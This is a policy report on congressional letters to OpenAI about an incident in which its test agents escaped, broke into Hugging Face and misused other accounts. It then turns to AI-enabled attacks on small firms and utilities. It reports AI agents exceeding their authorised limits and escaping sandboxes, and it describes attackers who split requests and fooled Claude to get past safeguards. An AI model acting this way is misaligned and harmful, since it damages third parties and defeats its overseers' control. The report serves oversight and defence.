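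On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they need to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) shows that the company answered both Hawley and Van Hollen with the same short statement about its published report (section 2). The statement did not address Van Hollen's request, which may have been the most practical of the six because agency specialists can understand technical records that congressional staff would struggle with.

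### What members wanted to know

| Subject | Ogles and Ramirez (both parties) | Casar and Matsui (Democrats) | Blumenthal (Democrat) | Hawley (Republican), as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the company knew | Why it did not notice sooner | Dates of the attack, its detection and first contact with Hugging Face | When it learned of other message boards, and when it told its board's safety committee | What leaders did after staff saw agents misbehave |
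| Why testing continued | Not raised | When OpenAI could have stopped the attack, and why it was safe to resume training | Why it released Astra weeks after the intrusion | Why it took no stronger action |
| Which safeguards were on | How the models got past them | Monitoring, safety training and safeguards required by OpenAI's own policy | How staff missed nearly 20,000 public messages | Internal policies and procedures |
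| Who else was affected | Accounts on other services | Other accounts, companies and users of flawed software | Every website the agents used | Other cases of models "going rogue" |
| Whether auditors were free | Not raised | Only in Casar's follow-up | Limits on dates, data and logs | Auditors' limited view of causes and aftermath |
| What will change | How to secure testing | New safeguards, and a guarantee against recurrence | How Astra's design affects oversight | Steps taken since the intrusion |

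Members of both parties asked about slow detection, safeguards and other victims. Hawley and Blumenthal both objected to the limits on METR and Redwood Research (section 5). The two senators had already worked together on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, so their agreement is not surprising. Ogles and Hawley were the only Republicans who made these requests, too few to show what their party wants to know.

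Other subjects came from one side or one member. Casar and his colleagues asked whether OpenAI had told the police or any government agency, and whether it would keep pursuing AI that could improve itself. Hawley asked about liability. Ogles and Ramirez raised the problem of guardrails that stop defenders from analysing an attack. The senators who wrote to the administration in August also raised it (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), but Casar and Blumenthal did not.

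Some questions were much more likely than others to produce useful answers. Casar and Matsui asked for two figures: how many times in the past year a model used inside OpenAI had gone beyond its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. A low figure might only mean that OpenAI had looked in few places, which is presumably why the members also asked what prevented "a complete accounting".

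The members also wrote in their letter that in February 2026 OpenAI released a model it rated as high-risk for hacking without certain safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework prescribed. OpenAI explained that the model could not work independently for long periods, but admitted that it lacked robust tests of this ability. The members asked what OpenAI would do now that its models had clearly shown that ability.

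The members asked for guardrails that would "guarantee" no recurrence. No developer could honestly guarantee that, so the request invites an empty promise. Long lists of questions also let a company answer the easy ones at length and claim to have cooperated.

Blumenthal's questions covered the months before July. He asked for a list of all related incidents because Time magazine had quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that they had been happening inside the company for a while. Outside researchers had suggested that by June OpenAI knew its agents were using a German wiki and had cut off their access. If they are right, the company's published timeline omits another warning sign. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI first knew that agents were using other sites and why it had not said so.

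### Three of Hawley's questions

Hawley's letter criticized OpenAI's report and asked questions. The first two questions below are based on his criticisms, and the third is in his own words.

*Why did testing continue after staff saw agents misbehaving?* A complete answer would cover late May, 27 June and the restart on 7 July separately. For each, it would give the names or roles of those who saw the evidence and those who made the decision, the alternatives they considered and any objections. It would include messages and incident records from the time, because people's memories of a decision change once they know how it turned out.

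The dates and OpenAI's reasons for the restart are already public (section 2), but the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue on 27 June are not. According to The Next Web's summary, OpenAI says staff did not understand the implications of what they saw in late May. This may be true, but it leaves out who those people were and whom they told.

An answer that employees followed the procedures in force at the time would be evasive, because it would not tell Hawley whether those procedures required anyone to stop the test. A reply that described only the new 30-minute rule for pausing tests would have the same fault, because that rule applies to future tests.

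*What did OpenAI leave out of its report, and what did it keep from the auditors?* OpenAI could answer with a table giving the subject of each redaction and the reason for it, such as an unpatched flaw, a trade secret or legal advice. A second table would list each request from METR and Redwood Research, with its date and OpenAI's response. Committee staff could then ask to see a few redacted passages and check whether the stated reasons fit.

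Much of this is already public for METR's report, because METR described its terms (section 5). Less is public about OpenAI's own report. Blumenthal also asked whether the auditors received data on the German wiki, which METR's agreed questions did not clearly cover.

Answering that METR found no undisclosed redactions that mattered to its conclusions would be accurate but evasive, because OpenAI had helped to choose the period and questions those conclusions covered. Answering "We provided everything within the agreed scope" would be evasive for the same reason.

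*"Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"* OpenAI could describe its own position to Hawley, though it cannot settle the law. In a full answer, it would say whether it accepts responsibility for what its agents did, whether it has compensated Hugging Face or the owners of the other accounts, whether its insurance covers autonomous incidents, and which changes to the law it would support. The public record contains plenty of legal argument about liability (section 6) but little about what OpenAI has offered its victims.

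OpenAI could avoid the question by saying that liability depends on the facts of each case. It could also avoid it by describing its support for national safety rules, since a company can support such rules and still oppose paying for damage. According to IAPP, OpenAI was promoting national safety rules to Congress that same week.

### Trade secrets, security and lawsuits

OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to publish some of what members requested. Its logs probably contain other people's passwords, private data and working attacks, and publishing them unedited could help someone repeat the intrusion. These risks are a good reason to resist Casar's demand for public release, but they only weakly justify stopping a few committee staff from reading the logs in a secure room, since OpenAI let three outside assessors read a large share of the agents' transcripts.

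A company has no right to refuse a congressional subpoena because it asks for trade secrets. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so rivals cannot use that law to obtain what the company hands over. But the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they disclose in official proceedings, so the company depends largely on the committee's promise of confidentiality. It can reduce the risk by offering documents for inspection without copies, or by removing technical details that the committee doesn't need. Such removals can cover details that may be valuable to a competitor, such as the size of a model's training run, without covering facts that are not, such as the date on which an engineer saw an alert.

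A company can usually answer questions about software flaws partly in public and partly in private. Casar and Matsui asked how many previously unknown flaws the models had found and whether the software makers had fixed them. OpenAI could publish the number of flaws and their status, then privately describe any that were still unfixed.

Companies can also brief Congress in a classified setting. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House committee staff a classified briefing on their new models and the implications for critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A classified setting makes sense when the discussion involves intelligence about foreign hackers or secret government tests. But only the government can classify information, so a company cannot make embarrassing facts secret by sharing them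 in a classified briefing. Staff should ask at the end which points they may repeat, because members may otherwise be unable to use the information in a public hearing.

Lawsuits make companies more cautious. Fifteen states warned OpenAI in August that courts could penalise it for failing to preserve records, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Anything the company writes to Congress could also become evidence against it, so its lawyers will want to remove words such as "should have", which OpenAI used in its August blog post. But litigation does not legally excuse a company from answering a subpoena. The Supreme Court held in 1929 that Congress can demand information for its own work even if the answers might be useful in a lawsuit.

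Committees also claim the right to decide whether a company can withhold confidential legal advice. A company that hands over this advice voluntarily may lose the right to keep it confidential in court, so some companies prefer to be subpoenaed first. Individuals can refuse to answer if they might incriminate themselves, but companies cannot. The engineers who approved the July restart could therefore decline to testify about it, but OpenAI would still have to produce their messages.

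Employees who raised concerns also need protection when investigators ask for their names. Alabama demanded the names of everyone who had raised concerns before the intrusion. The list could help investigators find the best witnesses, but it would also identify them to managers and possibly the public. The 15 states had asked OpenAI to ensure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing, and a committee that asks for names should add the same condition.

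### How to check an answer

A staff member does not need to understand how a model works to find most gaps in a reply. Five checks cover a good deal:

1. Divide each question into its parts and mark every part as answered, partly answered or skipped. Casar's list of nine open matters is roughly the result of this exercise.
2. Compare dates with records that the company does not control, such as Hugging Face's logs or the times of posts on the German wiki.
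3. Look for words that narrow a statement, as in OpenAI's July assurance about models planned for release (section 5).
4. Ask for the document behind any summary of a decision.
5. Put the same question to somebody else. CISA and the FBI can say when OpenAI contacted them, and JFrog can say when it received each report of a flaw.

Members' own claims also need checking. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later, but Casar wrote that it let evaluations continue after both the 27 June and 5 July alerts. Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had allowed the auditors data on only one week, although METR's agreement covered 18 days. Neither error affects the main complaint, but each is easy to correct at length, which lets the company avoid the harder questions.

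Casar's nine complaints also vary in strength. He wanted to know what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took, but OpenAI had partly explained this in August. His complaint about the task prompt is stronger, because both OpenAI and METR had described the prompt without publishing it. The hardest omission to excuse is OpenAI's failure to say whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency, which it could have done in a sentence without revealing a trade secret.

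### What the inquiries produced

The inquiries produced little new public information. The clearest result was OpenAI's reply to Casar and Matsui, which, according to Casar, acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote without describing or counting them. OpenAI published its technical report two days after the deadline in their August letter, but it had announced the outside investigation on 29 July, before any of these requests. The letters probably weren't the reason for the report, though they may have affected its contents.

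The Senate held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's answers to Hawley were due. It was not the hearing the 19 Democrats had requested. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced their liability bill on 1 October, the day of the deadline, so they must have drafted it without a full set of answers unless OpenAI replied early.

Other bills came too soon for the letters to have influenced them. Within days of OpenAI's first disclosure, House members proposed the AI Kill Switch Act and a bill requiring independent security audits, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. IAPP, citing Semafor, reported that the main reason for the negotiations was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned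 that AI could cause human extinction.

The questions could still be useful to a committee willing to issue subpoenas. Before the November elections, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won a majority. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to the idea, but Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might resist losing some authority. A new committee could start with the records from 27 June and the number of earlier escapes, because OpenAI's published accounts cover these least.

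## Questions about small businesses and critical infrastructure

The inquiries into OpenAI concerned an attack on a company with its own security team and AI expertise. Members of Congress also ask about organisations that have neither, such as small businesses, rural hospitals and local water utilities. Members usually ask government officials these questions, although AI companies hold the records of how attackers use their models.

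### Why small operators are easier to attack

Software can raise an alarm, but somebody has to investigate it. Many small organisations have no full-time security staff and may have nobody to do this. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, told a House hearing in December 2025 that automated tools first flagged the espionage campaign and people then investigated it.

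Patching is slow even in larger organisations. Michael Coates, an investor and former security chief, cited Verizon's 2025 breach report at the hearing published as the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws in their network edge devices, such as the gateways that let staff work from home, and the median fix took 32 days. Mass attacks on flaws in CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities can begin within a median of five days. Coates did not break the figures down by size of organisation, but small firms are probably slower than average.

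Infrastructure operators often can't switch equipment off to update it. A shop can restart its gateway overnight, but a water utility first has to check that the update won't stop its pumps. In a November letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months. Large banks and power companies have this problem too, but they have staff to manage it.

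AI may also make small targets more attractive, because even a small ransom can be profitable if an AI agent carries out most of the attack. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. He told a House hearing on 4 June 2026 that small operators in water, healthcare and local government might not have been worth an attacker's time before, but could be now.

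These organisations are unlikely to get trusted access to the strongest models. According to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026), the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, said the most advanced model had gone to roughly 50 large companies. Schemes that vet individual security workers don't help firms with no security staff. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, complained in a letter published by Senate Democrats (2026) that the labs' schemes did not adequately account for state and local governments, especially small and rural ones.

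Federal help has shrunk at the same time. Senator Mark Warner (2026) told state governors that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025. The White House had also ended federal support for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had given free security help to 19,000 state, local, territorial and tribal members. Warner wrote that many members could not afford paid membership.

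### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI models find flaws faster than software makers repair them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. In June, Jack Cable, chief executive of the software security company Corridor, told the House hearing that only 6 percent of the 1,500 flaws Anthropic had disclosed, or about 90, had been fixed.

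By November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a repair rate of about 4 percent. If the June and November counts are comparable, repairs more than doubled in five months while unrepaired flaws more than tripled.

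The ledger may omit some fixes. But even a complete count would overstate how well small firms are protected, because a fix helps only the customers who install it.

Cable told the hearing that "we won't be able to patch our way out of this". Even Mythos was finding buffer overflows, a type of programming error known since 1972. Rewriting old software in safer programming languages can remove whole classes of error at once. Cable said some of this work once took years and cost millions of dollars, but AI could now do it in weeks for thousands. Corridor sells tools for writing secure code with AI, so Cable has a commercial interest in this approach. Still, the approach suits small firms because the software makers do most of the work.

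The open letter of August 2026, signed by companies including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. It asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, security companies to build AI defences that infrastructure operators could use, and frontier AI companies to provide "significant funding, training, and hands-on support". Axios connected the warning to a recent wave of attacks, including one on American water systems that used an apparently AI-generated script.

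Hands-on support would probably help a small utility most, since it may already know that its equipment is out of date but have nobody to replace it. But the signatories made no commitments (see section 1). A useful pledge would have specified how many utilities they would help and by what date.

### Letters to officials

| Date | From | To | Main request about these groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2023 | Senators Hickenlooper and Tillis | Acting National Cyber Director | How AI products could make small businesses more resilient |
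| 2 December 2025 | Senators Hassan and Ernst | National Cyber Director | Which agencies were helping the organisations attacked through Claude |
| 7 May 2026 | Senator Schumer | Homeland Security Secretary | How local governments would get patches, warnings and testing |
| 13 May 2026 | 35 House members | National Cyber Director | A plan for handling AI-found flaws and helping operators install fixes |
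| 4 June 2026 | Senator Warner | State governors | Find operators without basic security and arrange money or partners for them |
| 13 October 2026 | Senators Cantwell and Rounds | Director of National Intelligence and White House science adviser | Stronger standards, independent testing and defensive AI |
| 17 November 2026 | Senators Cantwell and Rounds | Director of National Intelligence | Get defensive AI to small businesses, hospitals and utilities |

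All seven letters went to officials and none to an AI company. This makes sense because government agencies run the programmes that help small operators, and Congress funds those agencies. But officials cannot say how many small firms attackers have targeted with Claude or ChatGPT unless the developers share that information.

About nine months after ChatGPT appeared, Hickenlooper and Tillis wrote to ask whether cybercrime had increased because criminals were adapting open models, and which industries attackers were targeting. Nearly three years later, officials still lacked the data to answer properly. At the June 2026 hearing, Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how Congress could make decisions about AI when most attacks on infrastructure went unreported. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recommended more resources for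 CISA and better communication with victims. CIRCIA will eventually supply some of the missing reports, but its size limits exempt many small firms (section 4).

Hassan and Ernst asked about the 2025 espionage campaign, including whether the hackers had attacked government contractors and whether the director knew of similar cases. They did not ask about small businesses. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the White House's AI plan had little on cybersecurity, although it directed agencies to help infrastructure organisations track and counter AI threats.

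The 35 House members, from both parties, made the most detailed request. They wanted a plan for checking, sorting and prioritising large numbers of flaw reports, and practical help for operators with old systems or few security staff. They also asked whether existing law would be enough if an attack was imminent and "involuntary patching" became necessary. Such patching could protect a firm that does not read security warnings, but an untested update could shut down a pump or a hospital system. The members asked for a written answer within 45 days, by 27 June.

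In November, Cantwell and Rounds wrote that a coordinated national strategy was still missing, so whatever officials had produced since May had not satisfied them. Their October letter had been mainly about testing and standards for AI models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. In November they proposed a national challenge to cut the time between finding a critical flaw and protecting the systems that have it, with NIST measuring the results. That time would be a better measure of progress than the number of flaws found. Warner introduced a bill in June that would make CISA update its infrastructure security plans with regulators and industry, according to his office's *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country’s Cybersecurity Plans* (2026).

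### What companies and experts answered

The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, inviting him to testify about the espionage campaign. Graham appeared for the company on 17 December, alongside Coates, Royal Hansen of Google and the head of a quantum security company.

Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack and how it could be quicker next time. Graham explained that detection took that long because the hackers had hidden their location, divided the work into harmless-looking pieces and persuaded Claude that it was doing ethical work. Magaziner then moved on, and Graham did not say how quickly Anthropic would now detect a similar attack.

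Magaziner suggested that a request to find one's own weaknesses should raise "an instant flag". Such a flag would catch some attackers, but also small firms that ask a chatbot to check their settings because they cannot afford a consultant. Since legitimate requests far outnumber malicious ones (section 7), most flags would probably be wrong.

Magaziner also asked what regulation would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate guardrails. Hansen described Google's Secure AI Framework, which is a voluntary set of practices, and an industry coalition that shares tools. Nobody defined "adequate" or took up the suggestion of a national baseline.

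Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked Anthropic's Graham what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see when someone misused an AI tool. Graham did not know. Two weeks earlier, Hassan and Ernst had asked the National Cyber Director when Anthropic notified the government. In both cases, Congress was asking one party what the other knew or had done. Strong could have learned more by asking which agency Anthropic had told, on what date, and whether it had handed over the list of targets.

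Strong ended by asking what CISA should do first if money was short. Graham wanted channels for sharing intelligence and a list of infrastructure to protect, Hansen wanted organisations to modernise old systems, and Coates wanted information sharing and automated defences. None of them explained who would pay for a small operator's new equipment.

Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reported that Anthropic also briefed the committee's members on Mythos in May 2026. A person who attended told CyberScoop that members asked about America's lead in computing power and whether the federal government, including CISA, was using Mythos. The meeting was closed, so small operators could learn little from the answers.

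The June hearing came closest to addressing the problem. Ogles asked how rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities could use advanced AI tools without getting "more alerts, more confusion". Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, recommended security grants. Cable replied that attackers often exploit basic weaknesses, which can be fixed without a frontier model, and that product makers should remove the flaws.

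Vince Fong, a California Republican, then asked how to keep small water districts from falling behind while companies with good tools got patches. Cable again recommended better products, and AI to detect attacks in the meantime. Joyce pointed to the threat reports that Google publishes for defenders. Both answers are reasonable, but neither Cable nor Joyce said who would read the reports and install the patches for a water district.

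Ramirez asked who would be responsible if an automated security system shut down a city's water supply by mistake. Guariglia did not know, and was unsure what recourse residents would have. A small utility considering AI defences needs an answer before it lets a program disconnect its equipment.

The Senate hearing of 30 September covered ways to protect federal, state and local computer systems, but most of the discussion LaCasse reported was about AI developers. Senator Josh Hawley complained that AI executives admitted their products were out of control and then denied responsibility. The witnesses LaCasse names were two AI researchers and the law professor Paul Ohm, so nobody from a lab was there to reply. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wanted companies to disclose incident logs to third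 parties. Both measures might prevent some future attacks, but neither addresses what a town should do about its old equipment.

### A 15-person firm with an unpatched gateway

Suppose a company with 15 employees repairs pumps for rural water utilities. Its staff log in from home through a gateway, and an outside technician updates the gateway once a month. The gateway's maker releases a patch for a serious flaw on day 0. Attackers start using the flaw on day 5, and the technician's next visit is on day 22.

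The firm is exposed to active attacks for 17 days. If the chance of a break-in is 5 percent a day (an invented figure), the chance of at least one over the period is 58 percent (1 − 0.95^17). The next table uses different values for the two dates.

| Attacks begin | Firm installs the patch | Days exposed | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 22 | 21 | 66% |
| Day 5 | Day 22 | 17 | 58% |
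| Day 1 | Day 7 | 6 | 26% |
| Day 5 | Day 7 | 2 | 10% |

A guardrail that delays attackers by four days lowers the firm's risk from 66 to 58 percent. Patching within a week lowers it to 26 percent, even if attackers start on day 1. A guardrail could also deter some attackers. If it halved the daily chance and delayed attacks until day 5, the risk for a firm that patches on day 22 would fall to 35 percent. So guardrails are worth having, but in this example the firm gains more from a faster update.

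How much a guardrail helps also depends on how the intruder works:

| Intruder's method | Would a guardrail on a hosted model stop it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a hosted model for an attack on the gateway | Often, if the request is obvious | Automatic updates |
| Splits the attack into harmless-looking requests | Sometimes, but perhaps too late | A quick warning from the developer |
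| Uses a stolen trusted-access account | Less often, because the account has fewer restrictions | Better account security and monitoring |
| Runs an open-weight model with its refusals removed | No | Automatic updates, or a safer gateway |
| Uses conventional hacking tools | No | Automatic updates, or a safer gateway |
| Logs in with an employee's stolen password | No | A second login step, such as a security key |

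An agent that escapes from a developer's own test could also attack a firm. Guardrails may be off during the test, so the firm would depend on the developer's sandbox and monitoring. The agent could use the firm's systems even if the firm was not its target. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents used a Modal customer's application only as a base (section 2).

The rows on open-weight models and conventional tools matter a great deal. The written evidence in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026) describes criminals who used AI to help find and exploit a zero-day. Google reported the flaw to the software's maker, which patched it before the criminals could launch a planned mass attack. Joyce told the hearing that the criminals lacked access to the powerful new models then in the news. They had built a harness, which is software that directs a model through a task, around a less advanced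 model. As of June, this was Google's only confirmed case of attackers developing a zero-day exploit with AI, though Joyce expected that other such exploits were already in use.

Criminals can also buy supposedly jailbroken chatbots for as little as $99 a month, although Joyce said some of these offers were fake. If such a service secretly relies on a hosted model, that model's guardrails might still hinder it. The model's developer could also look for unusual patterns of use, like the thousands of repetitive prompts that Joyce said a North Korean group had sent to analyse exploits.

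The pump company's cheapest protection is probably a gateway that updates itself. The company should also require a second login step and keep backups that an intruder cannot reach from the network. The water utilities have a strong reason to demand these measures in their contracts, because an intruder might find passwords for the utilities' control systems on the company's computers.

If the firm is attacked anyway, it is unlikely to have the hardware and staff to run a large open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. It could paste its logs into a hosted model, but a guardrail might block the analysis. It would then need an outside security company or emergency help from the model's developer. A phone line staffed at weekends might be more useful than an application form for trusted access.

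### Questions that test a guardrail claim

A developer may report that its guardrails block 99 percent of harmful requests. This does not tell a legislator how much safer the pump company is. More specific questions would help:

| Question for the developer | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How many attacks on small organisations went through your models last year, and how many did you stop before a break-in? | Dated counts from account investigations, checked against victims' logs |
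| How long could attackers use your model before you banned them? | The median and longest times from first harmful request to ban |
| What could a blocked attacker use instead? | Tests of the same attack with open-weight models and conventional tools |
| Do your guardrails cover attacks on old and cheap equipment? | Outside tests using flaws in devices that small firms own, with the hours spent |
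| How often do you refuse to help a small firm under attack? | Refusal rates on real attack logs, using ordinary accounts |
| How many small firms and utilities have trusted access? | Members and applicants by size and sector, with approval times |
| How many victims did you warn? | The numbers identified, contacted and reached, with dates |
| How many customers installed fixes for the flaws your model found? | Scans of internet-facing devices before and after each patch |

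The question about alternatives is the most important for judging what a guardrail achieves. Blocking the hosted model gives the firm little protection if an open-weight model can produce the same attack in an extra hour, but it gives the firm time to patch if the attacker would need another month. Developers already run such tests. After the June suspension, for example, Anthropic checked whether weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable (section 8).

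Developers will struggle to answer the first question exactly, because they may not know how large a target is and can't count attacks they don't detect. A minimum figure would still be useful, particularly if CISA could compare it with victims' reports. It would also show whether developers look for attacks on small organisations at all, or mainly investigate those on governments and large companies.

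Officials should answer the last question too, because most developers cannot see whether a utility has installed a patch. NIST could define how to measure this, as Cantwell and Rounds proposed, and CISA could publish results by sector without naming the operators that are still exposed.

### Restricting models or widening access

Magaziner and Cable disagreed about this at the June hearing. Magaziner thought the country was lucky that Anthropic had given defenders a head start with Mythos. Some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him the model found thousands of vulnerabilities they had not known about. He wanted a vetting process that did not depend on a developer's goodwill, and asked what would stop a company from selling such a model to the highest bidder.

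Cable favored making strong models more widely available so that defenders could use them before attackers did. In reply to Magaziner, he said that open-weight models were only a couple of months behind and that attackers could already use similar abilities. Meserole estimated the gap at four to six months, down from 12 to 18 months.

A restriction can still help, within the limits Cable describes. The banks evidently valued a head start of a few months. The pump company would benefit only if the maker of its gateway had access to the model, found the flaw, released a patch and got the firm to install it before attackers caught up. Because so few repairs are complete, many small firms will probably still be exposed when the head start ends.

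Simply giving small firms the models would not solve this. Joyce warned that a security team faces "immediate patch fatigue" if it receives an unsorted list of thousands of flaws, and the pump company doesn't have a security team. Attackers could also steal the firms' accounts. The 35 House members cited a press report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through a supplier's systems, despite Anthropic's restrictions.

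Guariglia raised a different objection to restriction, that the government might give the best security tools to companies the administration favours and leave others vulnerable. Published eligibility rules would reduce that risk. They should also cover organisations that protect small operators, because a list based on size or existing security expertise would leave them out.

The best approach is probably to restrict the most dangerous functions for anonymous users and widen access among the suppliers that small organisations depend on. These suppliers include device makers, open-source maintainers, and the contractors who look after small firms' computers. One contractor may serve dozens of clients, so vetting contractors reaches far more firms than asking each firm to apply. But an attacker who takes over a contractor's account could reach all those clients, so the developer should require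 strong account security and limit what the account can do.

Giving suppliers access to AI models doesn't cover the cost of installation. Even a contractor with an excellent model has to visit the pump company and test the new gateway, and will charge for the time. Grants could pay for this, as Joyce suggested, and AI companies could contribute some of the funding and hands-on support they called for in August.
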